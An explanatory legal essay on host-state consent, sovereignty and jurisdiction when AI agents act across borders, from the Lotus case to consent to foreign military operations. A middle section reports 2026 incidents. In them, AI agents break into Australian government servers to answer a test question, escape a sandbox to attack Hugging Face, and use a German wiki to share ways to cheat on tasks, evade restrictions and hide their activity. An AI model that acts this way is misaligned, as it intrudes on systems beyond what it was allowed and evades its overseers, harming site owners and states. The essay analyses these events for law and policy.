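# Host-state consent and sovereignty when AI systems act across borders

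## When does an AI system act in another country, and why does that country's permission matter?

Host-state consent is the permission that one state gives another to act on its territory. A state normally needs it to keep troops at a base in another country, send detectives there to interview a witness or fly military aircraft through its airspace. Consent is required because each state has exclusive authority over its territory, and a government that sends its people or machines into another country without consent takes some of that authority for itself.

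AI systems bring this old requirement into less familiar settings. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, moving or buying something, without a human approving each step. A government can fly one over a foreign country as an armed drone, or plant one in a foreign network. Companies sell agents that browse websites, fill in forms and write files on machines in countries where neither the company nor its customer has any presence.

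The host state is the state where the action takes place, whether on its territory or in its networks. The acting state is a state that deploys the system abroad, through its own organs or through people under its direction. A private firm may be the developer, which builds the AI model, the deployer, which puts it to work on a task, or both. The firm's home state is the state where it is based and regulated.

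### Sovereignty and the three kinds of jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory and its governmental functions. van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024), in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, the report of a group of European and Chinese international lawyers, describe two sides to it: the power to make and enforce rules, and protection against interference from outside. Consent follows from the protective side, since a state that may keep other governments out may also let them in. (The phrase "sovereign AI" is about something else. As Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, recount, governments and the chip maker Nvidia use it for a country's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce.)

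Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events, and lawyers commonly divide it into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a state's courts to hear cases. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out state authority by such means as arrest, search or seizure. Some writers, such as van Benthem and colleagues, count only two kinds and include the work of courts in both, because courts develop rules as well as apply them.

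The division matters because the three powers do not extend equally far beyond a state's borders. The European Union's data protection law covers firms anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and an EU court may fine such a firm. But EU officials may not enter the firm's office in Nairobi and seize its computers unless Kenya agrees.

### The Lotus case

The classic authority on this question is the Lotus case, which arose from a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas in the Aegean, sinking it and killing eight Turkish nationals. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine for manslaughter. France objected that Turkey could not try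 a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship unless Turkey could point to a rule allowing the trial. The two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

In 1927 the Court found for Turkey. It reasoned that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty allows it. Within its own territory, however, a state may apply its laws and open its courts to cases about events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkish police had arrested Demons in a Turkish port. If they had gone to Marseille to seize him, they would have broken international law, however strong the case against him. The Court also gave weight to the fact that the deaths occurred on the Turkish ship, which it treated as equivalent to Turkish soil.

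Only half of this has aged well. The Court left states a wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, and van Benthem and colleagues report that lawyers no longer accept it in that form. States do object when a foreign legislature overreaches, and a state that makes rules for foreigners abroad now has to show some link to the conduct. The accepted links are:

- territory, which covers conduct that begins in the state or is completed there
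- the nationality of the person who acts
- the nationality of the victim
- a threat to the state's vital interests, such as its security
- a short list of crimes, among them genocide, that any state may punish

The ban on exercising power in another country has not loosened in the same way. Enforcement abroad still needs either the foreign government's valid consent or a specific grant of authority under international law. States repeated this rule in the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, whose text the Council of the European Union published in 2025. Under Article 5, nothing in the treaty entitles a party to perform, on another state's territory, functions that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities. The treaty does not yet bind anyone. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 96 countries have signed it,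 not including the United States, but only three of the necessary forty have ratified it. The ban applies anyway because it is already customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

### Three ways of reaching abroad

An AI system can reach into another country in three ways, and they do not raise the permission question with equal force.

The clearest case is when a machine physically enters another country, such as when a drone or driverless truck crosses the border or an underwater robot surfaces in a harbour. The host state has the same authority over the machine whether a person steers it from inside, from another continent, or not at all.

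An AI system can act in another country by running commands on a computer there, even though only signals cross the border. If an agent logs in to a server in Kenya and deletes a file, the deletion happens in Kenya. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states have jurisdiction over the information technology infrastructure on their territory.

Territorial rules are harder to apply to online interactions. The American Society of International Law's *Beyond National Jurisdiction* points out that the devices are on state territory, but the interactions between them do not take place there in any traditional sense. Every visit to a foreign web page makes a foreign server do some work, yet nobody thinks each visit needs a government's permission. The usual test is whether the data was open to the public. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of how international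 law applies to cyber operations, treats reading publicly available data as an act inside the reader's own country, even when the server is abroad. It distinguishes this from accessing data on a private computer abroad that the owner never meant to make public.

Location can also be hard to establish. A cloud provider may split one job across servers in several countries. An agent chooses websites and tools as it works, so the person who set the task may not know in advance which countries it will involve.

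Sometimes only an AI agent's effects reach another country, as when an agent running entirely in one country posts a false story that people read in another, or places trades that move prices on another country's exchange. Many states claim the power to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, especially in competition law. Outside economic law this claim is more contested, and it is unclear how substantial the effects must be. Van Benthem and colleagues warn that online "everything can be argued to affect almost everything else", which would leave every state free to regulate everyone.

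When an AI system operating abroad has effects in a country, that country usually has grounds to apply its own law afterwards, but it seldom has a right to be asked beforehand, as it does when a drone crosses its border. Governments face a stricter standard than private parties. International law forbids a state to interfere coercively in another's affairs, such as its elections, even if the agent never leaves the interfering state's territory.

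### Whose agent is it?

Whether a state or a company runs an AI agent matters because sovereignty is a claim that states hold against other states. If an intelligence service's AI agent breaks into a computer at another country's ministry, that country's government has a complaint against the intelligence service's government under international law. If a company's agent does the same thing, that is first a matter for the police and courts of the country where the computer is located.

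Governments have mostly written their positions this way. Ireland, in its 2023 statement on international law in cyberspace, describes the breach of sovereignty as one that an operation "attributable to another state" may cause, and Germany likewise describes sovereignty as protection against interference attributable to foreign states. Attribution is the legal test for treating conduct as a state's own. (How much an operation must do inside a network before it breaches sovereignty is a separate dispute.)

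Sources do not fully agree that a violation of sovereignty must be attributable to a state. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, treats attribution to a state as a precondition but records disagreement over whether private actors can violate territorial sovereignty by themselves. A teaching module from the UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, counts unauthorised access by "third parties" without the host country's permission as a violation, though its example is of a government searching for the source of an attack. The narrower reading, which requires attribution to a state, has more support. *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) describes the classical position as one in which private persons mattered to international law only as the agents, proxies or property of states.

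"Permission" therefore has two meanings. A state acting abroad needs the host state's consent, while a company needs whatever the host's domestic law requires, which for computers is usually authorisation from whoever controls the machine. The cybercrime convention would oblige its parties to make it an offence to intentionally access a computer system, or damage or delete data, "without right", and to make companies liable for taking part. Intent is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, because a prosecutor still has to find a person or company that meant it to happen.

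International law still applies through the home state. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by writers from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law does not bind companies, but that states arguably have a duty to take care over the agents they allow companies to develop and deploy on their territory. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. Germany's version is that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states, whether by governments or private parties. The word "knowingly" narrows the duty considerably when a commercial product causes harm by misbehaving without warning.

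### An example with four countries

Suppose a user in the Netherlands asks an agent to collect records from a Kenyan ministry's website. A US company sells the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. The ministry's site runs on a server in Nairobi.

| State | What happens there | How the agent reaches it | Whose permission is in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The user gives the instruction and receives the records | It does not reach in from abroad; the task starts here | Nobody's; Dutch law governs the user |
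| United States | The company has its base | It need not reach it at all | Nobody's; US law governs the company |
| Ireland | The agent's software runs | Commands run on a computer there | The owner of the servers, by contract |
| Kenya | The ministry's server answers the agent's requests | Commands run on a computer there, and any harm to the records falls there too | The ministry, as operator of the site |

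When the agent collects records from the Kenyan ministry's website, no machine enters Kenya's territory and no state is acting. If the records are on public pages, the agent may do what any visitor may do, subject to Kenyan law and the site's terms. If it guesses a password to reach records behind a login, it has probably done something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the offence is complete in Kenya. The ministry's permission would have prevented the offence, but the ministry would have given it as the operator of a website, much as a bank or a newspaper might.

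If the ministry's site were on a rented server in South Africa, the answer would change. The commands would run in South Africa, a fifth country that the user has no reason to think about, and only the effects would occur in Kenya. Kenya would still have a claim to apply its law, either because of those effects or because the victim is the Kenyan state, a ground that the cybercrime convention also recognises.

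The Lotus rule also limits what Kenya can do in response. Its parliament can forbid what the agent did and its courts can try the company, but its police cannot seize the servers in Ireland or question the user in Amsterdam unless the Irish or Dutch government agrees. The Netherlands, Ireland and the United States may also have grounds to apply their own laws to the same activity. Customary international law has no rule for ranking these claims. The convention would only require states that learn of each other's investigations to consult, as appropriate.

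If the user is instead a Dutch detective looking for evidence, the Netherlands becomes an acting state and Kenya a host state. In the Tallinn experts' view, the detective may still have the agent read the public pages without asking anyone. Behind the login, permission from the ministry's webmaster may no longer be enough, because the Netherlands needs Kenya's consent as a state, from someone with the authority to give it. Even for a state's own investigation, the law is less firm than the Lotus judgment suggests. The Dutch government said in 2019 that the way sovereignty applies to cross-border investigations had not fully crystallised.

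## What have AI agents already done in foreign systems?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government server, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI's agents also took over part of a German website that spring, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Australian case is by far the best documented, because the government investigated it and a senator got a minister to hand over the correspondence.

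### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, kept a public website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agent's task as working out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. OpenAI was using the model internally, without the safeguards built into its public products.

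Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, assumed that OpenAI wanted the figure for commercial reasons. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement printed in ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) that the models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal test of how well they performed. If that is right, the agent entered a government system to answer a test question, and nobody needed the figure itself.

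The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal health data body, and failed. It then went to the Medicare portal, which blocked it repeatedly. The agent tried other routes until one gave it access to the server behind the public site, where it read public and non-public files and wrote at least one file. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so official accounts use both dates.

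Accounts differ on what the agent took. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. OpenAI published a fuller account eighteen days later, and Stanciuc, writing after that, reports that the agent did take login credentials. Nobody has suggested that it reached patient records.

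Besides the portal, OpenAI's agents entered other Australian systems that month. By early October the company had admitted to five, and it told the agencies one by one.

| Agency | What OpenAI's agents did | When OpenAI told the agency or its government |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Read non-public files behind the Medicare portal and wrote to the server | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed key to download survey totals | 10 September |
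| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used exposed login details to retrieve system settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to get round access controls, though the files it downloaded appear to have been public | 24 September |
| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Collected summary fire statistics that the service had not made public | 1 October |

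The fire statistics case shows how little can separate permitted use from intrusion. The agent queried a service open to anyone, but OpenAI says the queries "went beyond its intended use". By the Tallinn Manual's test, the agent crossed from public to non-public data within that one service.

### How the news reached Canberra

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which led staff to go back through billions of records of old training and evaluation runs. The security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using the agency's inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first noticed the message during a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon.

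These times are from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

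Two days later, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Albanese made the case public in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. That was 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the case and at least 29 more to write to anyone in Australia. The remaining 14 days passed within the Australian government.

### What the Australian government objected to

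Albanese objected to the access itself, the delay and the manner of the notice. When a reporter asked whether his complaint about the notice concerned its lateness or its form, he answered, "It was both" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI had written to a public mailbox when it could have contacted a minister or the cyber security centre. Guardian Australia later reported that the company had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

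Australia objected to the access even though Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that the government had since published it. He was concerned that nobody had intended the access, and compared the portal's defences to a low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report, also cites Marles as saying that this was the first time an AI agent was known to have got into the Australian government's systems without authorisation.

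OpenAI conceded nearly all of this. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, it admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologised for its response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the agencies affected. He said it had learned that it should give warning even when it has only partial information.

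Australia had a weaker legal case over OpenAI's notice of the break-in than over the break-in itself. The government asked for advice on whether the break-in was an offence, but no rule required OpenAI to report it, so Albanese was complaining that the company had broken an expectation that wasn't in Australian law. OpenAI and its US competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that, as matters stood, they could choose whether to tell the victim (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026).

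### The review and its recommendations

In September Albanese ordered a rapid review, which his department, PM&C, carried out with the cyber security, AI and social services agencies. On 10 November the government published eighteen recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government published the report some time after 11 November.

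PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, though it calls the company's cooperation since then constructive. It also criticises the Australian government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to recognise an unintended intrusion. Officials were unsure whether the incident was a new kind of event, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. This helps to explain why the matter took nine days to reach the prime minister's office after the email, which technical staff had handled as an ordinary report of a software weakness.

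The third recommendation, the most relevant to permission, asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reviewers want this to cover break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system takes against its developer's or user's intentions. Albanese went further than this wording and announced the reporting as a rule that companies will have to follow. The details will depend on AI legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027, along with the rest of its national AI standards.

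Another recommendation is to encourage disclosure by protecting developers who report incidents and near misses, much as Australia's "Limited Use" rules restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. This is in slight tension with a separate proposal to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by its model. A company that expects prosecution has less reason to search its old logs, and Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own.

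The reviewers also recommend closer ties with the leading AI companies, including staff exchanges, and encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia. They say the aim is leverage. Most of these companies are based abroad, and the evidence of what their agents did is in their own records, so a host state without a reporting law has to rely on their goodwill to see it.

The recommendations quoted here deal with what happens after something goes wrong. None would require a developer to ask Australia before its agents use Australian websites. This is realistic, because a developer cannot ask permission for a break-in it does not foresee.

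### A German wiki

The German case began in May 2026, a month before the Medicare intrusion. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, and turned it into a message board where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and Geo News carried it as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

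Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August, about three months after the activity started, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said efforts inside the company to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

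The researchers had to infer whose agents these were. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The messages dealt with the kind of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. This is strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and the insiders who spoke to Reuters supported that conclusion. But a site owner who had only the edit history would have had trouble proving it and would not have known which company to complain to.

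Permission is harder to judge here than in Australia. The site invites strangers to write on it, so an agent needed no special permission to make a single edit. But in June its moderator began deleting the agents' pages, and the agents made backup pages so that their messages would survive. The deletions were almost certainly a refusal of permission, which the moderator was entitled to give. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London regarded these as attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

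The moderator was therefore dealing with the agents more than two months before the public heard about them. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that German authorities knew anything. (It is also only an assumption that Germany is the host state, since a site's language does not show where its server is.)

### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of advanced models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out by exploiting a flaw in third-party software, then attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of the test's goal. ABC News reports that about 700 agents were involved.

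The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler dates the escape to around 9 July and the intrusion to 11 to 13 July in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until its staff found traces in system logs on the weekend of 18 July, and it told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, worked out that an AI agent had driven it from start to finish, and reported it to the FBI, but it still did not know whose agent it was.

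The agents also affected other companies' customers. On the way to Hugging Face, they used a sandbox that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI has said the agents accessed four accounts on four outside services, using one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only reading the other two.

This case is a weaker precedent for host-state consent than the other two because Hugging Face is a US company and complained to US police. Lowenstein Sandler does not say which countries the servers were in, so it is unclear whether the attack crossed a border. The case matters to other countries because it prompted the search that found the Australian cases.

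### Who asked, who ordered and who noticed

OpenAI asked no host state for permission in any of these cases, and there is no sign that a government was behind any of them. According to Albanese, the Australian case started with OpenAI's own research team. The Hugging Face attack arose from a company test, and the messages on the German wiki look like a by-product of other company tests. Any complaint against the United States would therefore have to rest on a failure of due diligence.

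No government detected any of the intrusions first. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, outside researchers spotted the messages on the German wiki, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. Kwon agreed at the parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light if his company had not sent its email.

The number of known cases depends largely on how hard developers look. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that by the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents and was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review. The number of organisations does not show how many countries the agents entered. Anthropic, whose own agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, told the hearing that it had searched for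 unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, but Australia has no independent way to check this.

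## What makes a state's consent valid?

The rules on consent between states cover what one state may permit another to do, such as flying armed drones over its territory or sending a police agent into a ministry's server. They would not have helped OpenAI, a private company, even if it had asked permission before its agents entered foreign systems.

Most of the rules come from the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to codify international law, finished them in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept most of them as customary law. Much of the detail on consent is in the commentary that the Commission published with them.

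### What consent can and cannot permit

Under Article 20, a state's valid consent to a "given act" by another state removes the wrongfulness of that act, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The underlying obligation remains in force, so if Kenya lets Dutch police search one server in Nairobi, they still may not search the server beside it or return to the first one after the permission expires.

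A host state can consent before or during an act. If it agrees only afterwards, the act was still unlawful when it happened, but the host has given up its right to complain. Article 45 covers this waiver.

Consent also applies only to the state that gives it, so a drone that takes off in one country, crosses a second and strikes in a third needs permission from all three.

Under Article 26, a host state cannot consent to conduct that violates a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which the international community of states as a whole accepts no departure. The Commission's list of these norms includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination. A government that lends another state a prison therefore cannot permit it to torture the prisoners.

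Consent to a military operation also leaves the rules on how to fight in place. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report, notes that consent mainly settles whether foreign forces may operate in the country. Consent cannot set aside humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, or human rights law. In practice, governments seem to give little attention to this. *Military Intervention by Consent and Its Relationship to International Human Rights Law* gives the impression that counterterrorism lawyers are indifferent once the host has agreed to air strikes, when "no one much bothers to ask" what limits it should have set.

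Many lawyers count the ban on using force against other states as a peremptory norm. If no consent can excuse a breach of such a norm, it is hard to see how an invited air strike could be lawful. The Commission's answer is that consent can affect whether there is a breach at all, so a state may validly accept a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose. On this reading, the ban doesn't cover force that the host has invited. Butchard's *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* starts from the same apparent contradiction to ask how much force a state can allow on its territory. Others, including Federica Paddeu in a paper for the International Law Association's committee, treat consent as a defence to a breach.

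### Who can give it

Which official can give valid consent depends on the act. Only the head of an embassy can let the local police inside it, but an ambassador could hardly agree to a military base in their home country. The International Law Commission considers how each state divides powers among its officials and whether the official had "ostensible authority", meaning that they appeared entitled to decide. The consent is open to challenge if the official had no authority and the acting state knew or should have known that.

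An official's authority to consent matters for drone and network operations, which intelligence services often arrange with each other. A foreign service can reasonably assume that its counterpart has the authority to approve shared surveillance, but it has less reason to assume that an intelligence chief can approve killings in his own country.

It is also doubtful that a regional government can consent for the state. Belgium sent troops to the newly independent Congo in 1960, and the resulting dispute raised the question of whether a regional authority, or only the central government, could invite foreign soldiers. The Commission points out that a state may be responsible for what its regional officials do even if they have no power to speak for it. In Australia, the Victorian health department decides who may use its survey data, but it almost certainly could not consent on Australia's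 behalf to a foreign intelligence service operating in the department's network.

Private owners can't give a state's consent either. The Commission confines Article 20 to consent by states, and a company's agreement has effect in international law only where a specific rule provides for it.

Consent is hardest to judge when two people claim to be the government. Some lawyers ask who controls the territory, while others ask who came to office lawfully or whom other states recognise. Viktor Yanukovych asked Russia for military support on 1 March 2014, after he had fled Kyiv and parliament had voted to remove him. He controlled almost nothing by then, and most governments gave his request no weight. But Adama Barrow controlled no territory when he took the oath as president of the Gambia at its embassy in Senegal in January 2017. His predecessor had lost the election but refused to leave. West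 African troops entered the country with Barrow's support, and there was little protest.

The difference probably lies in Barrow's election and wide recognition abroad, but there is no settled legal test. Eliav Lieblich's paper for the association's committee is titled "Why Can't We Agree on When Governments can Consent to External Intervention?"

### Express, tacit and implied consent

The Commission says that consent must be "freely given and clearly established", and that the state must actually have expressed it. An acting state may not presume consent because the host would have agreed if asked. No rule requires the consent to be in a signed document.

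Express consent is permission that a state has stated, as when Mali's government asked France in January 2013 for help against armed groups advancing from the north. France reported the request to the UN Security Council as it sent its forces in.

Tacit consent is permission that others infer from a state's conduct. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian revolutionary whom the British were shipping home for trial, escaped from the vessel at Marseille and swam ashore. A French gendarme caught him and helped the British take him back on board. France later demanded his return, but an arbitral tribunal found no breach of French sovereignty in 1911. The Commission explains the result as implicit consent through the gendarme's conduct. That fits with its rule against presumed consent, because the gendarme did something, and the tribunal did not have to guess what France would have wanted. (It is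 harder to square with the rule on authority, since a gendarme on a quayside would not normally decide such things for France.)

A treaty can also make silence count as consent. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that wants to do research in another state's coastal waters beyond the territorial sea can go ahead if the coastal state does not reply by a deadline. The researching state can rely on that silence because the coastal state agreed to the rule when it joined the treaty. Without such a treaty, silence before the event is very weak evidence of consent.

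A state acquiesces when it stays silent after an event and so loses its right to complain about it. In 1903, the umpire deciding Italy's claims against Venezuela rejected the claim of a trader named Gentini because no one had presented it for some thirty years. The same umpire allowed the claim of a man named Tagliaferro, although the injury was 31 years old, because the authorities had heard of it at once.

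There is no generally accepted time limit for bringing a claim, though the Swiss government suggested twenty to thirty years in 1970. A state loses its claim through delay if the other side could reasonably conclude that it had dropped the matter. A state that gives up a claim in words must also do so unequivocally. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Nauru had not waived its claim against Australia over mined-out phosphate land, because its statements at independence were unclear.

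These rules protect a host state that does not know what has happened. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it occurred. If a foreign government had been responsible, it could hardly have treated Australia's silence during those weeks as agreement or acquiescence.

### Does secret consent count?

Consent given in secret can be valid between the two governments. The International Law Commission's requirements concern whether the host really agreed, which it can do privately or publicly. But secrecy makes consent hard to prove, and an acting state that cannot "clearly establish" it will have trouble defending its actions if the host later denies having agreed.

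The UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN, and no party can rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the ICJ. A state with a secret strike agreement might therefore have valid permission that it could not put before the Court as a treaty.

Some lawyers want more openness. The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a private society of international lawyers, would have states notify the UN Secretary-General of any request that leads to military assistance. The resolution is not binding and covers only armed forces sent to help with unrest or terrorism below the level of civil war. It still supports the view that other states have an interest in knowing why foreign troops are in a country.

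The legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes in *Consent as Concealment* that the Obama administration relied on consent for nearly all its uses of force abroad. She grants that this helps to avoid conflict between states, which is one of the Charter's aims, but worries that the consent may be weak or ambiguous and that relying on it may hide other legal questions a strike raises. A reader who knows only that a host "consented" can't tell who agreed, to what, or until when. Byrne's *Consent and the use of force* (2016) examines these questions for the US drone strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen.

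### Limits and withdrawal

Article 20 protects only the act the host agreed to. In the Commission's examples, permission for another state's commercial aircraft to fly over the host's territory does not cover aircraft that carry troops, and permission to station soldiers for a set period does not cover keeping them there after it ends.

Breaching a condition of consent differs from exceeding a limit on it. The Commission says that breaking a condition will "not necessarily" take the conduct outside the consent. For example, if the host lets foreign troops stay in return for rent and the rent goes unpaid, the acting state has broken its promise, but its soldiers have not become an occupying army. The Commission gives no test for telling a limit from a condition.

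The Institut's more detailed resolution defines a request as including consent to the "terms and modalities" of the assistance, and obliges the assisting state to keep to them. Even if a treaty promises help, the resolution requires the host to make a fresh request for the specific case. The Commission accepts advance consent without a fresh request, and the International Law Association's committee is studying both advance and case-by-case consent.

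The leading case on the limits and withdrawal of consent is the ICJ's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), which the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) brought against Uganda. Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in Kinshasa in May 1997 with Ugandan and Rwandan help, and Ugandan troops stayed in the east to fight rebels who were attacking Uganda from there. Uganda claimed that its troops were in the country by consent until 11 September 1998, then in self-defence, and from July 1999 by consent again, under the Lusaka ceasefire agreement.

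The Court accepted that the DRC had consented at first, relying partly on a border security protocol the two governments signed in April 1998 and partly on the DRC's earlier failure to object. But it held that this consent covered only action against rebels near the border, and that the DRC could withdraw it at any time without formalities.

The harder question was when the DRC had withdrawn its consent. In late July 1998 Kabila announced the end of Rwanda's military presence and said this marked the end of all foreign forces in the country. The Court found this statement, which did not name Uganda, ambiguous about Ugandan forces. But the DRC accused Uganda of invading at a summit that ended on 8 August, and the Court held that any consent had been withdrawn by that date at the latest. Uganda's forces stayed and took more territory, and the Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on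 the use of force.

The Court read the Lusaka agreement, which set a timetable for foreign troops to leave, as a practical arrangement for ending the war. The agreement did not help Uganda, because a state does not consent to an intruder's presence by agreeing on how the intruder will withdraw. The Court made one small exception, for a border area in the Ruwenzori mountains covered by a later agreement.

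One judge disagreed. In the *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren*, he concluded that the DRC had consented to the Ugandan troops' presence until they left, through the Lusaka agreement and the later plans based on it, and on the conditions they contained. His reading gives weight to the fact that the DRC signed documents under which the troops would stay for months. The majority's reading seems better, because otherwise a government that could not expel an army would have to choose between a ceasefire and its legal claim.

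The Institut agrees with the Court on withdrawal and extends the same view to treaties, so a host could end military assistance at once even if it had promised a longer period. This goes further than ordinary treaty law, which holds states to agreed notice periods.

Coerced consent is invalid from the start. The Nuremberg tribunal rejected Germany's argument that Austria had agreed to its annexation in 1938, and found that consent obtained by threats would not have excused Germany anyway. The International Law Commission adds that error, fraud and corruption can also invalidate consent, and it looks to treaty law for guidance. Under that law, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening unlawful force. Economic pressure isn't treated the same way, so a host that agrees to drone flights because it needs a loan has probably given valid consent.

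### Consent that breaks the host's own law

A government may have authority to speak for its country and still agree to something its constitution forbids. *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy* (Deeks, 2013) gives two examples. The United States reportedly relied on Italy's consent when its agents took a terrorism suspect from a street in Milan into secret detention. Pakistan seems to have authorised strikes on members of Al Qaeda without regard to the rights Pakistani law protects.

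International law mostly ignores conflicts between a state's consent and its domestic law, because a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking an international agreement. This principle, which lawyers call supremacy, is meant to stop a government from escaping its promises by passing a statute. Deeks objects that in cases like Milan, it does the opposite of what people expect from international law. Two governments agree to something that neither the host's police nor its army could lawfully do, and the agreement counts as valid even though the person it harms had no part in it.

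Under a narrow exception in treaty law, a state may treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if that consent manifestly violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who has the power to conclude treaties. The exception might help where a constitution reserves decisions on foreign troops to parliament, but it does not cover violations of a constitutional right to a trial.

Deeks proposes that international law stop upholding these agreements, including those on intelligence and law enforcement. Her rule would give the acting state a reason to check the host's constitution before relying on a minister's assurance.

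The law blog Opinio Juris published two replies by the same writer. *International Versus Domestic Law* (2013) credits Deeks with exposing an ambiguity in the role of consent in the use of force. *Consent to the Use of Force, Jus Cogens, and Manifest Violations* (2013) accepts that the problem needs attention but would prefer a solution in domestic law.

A good practical argument supports that preference. Foreign officials are badly placed to interpret another country's constitution, and a host that regretted an agreement could always find a lawyer to argue that it was unconstitutional. An acting state could then never be sure its permission was valid, and might stop asking for permission.

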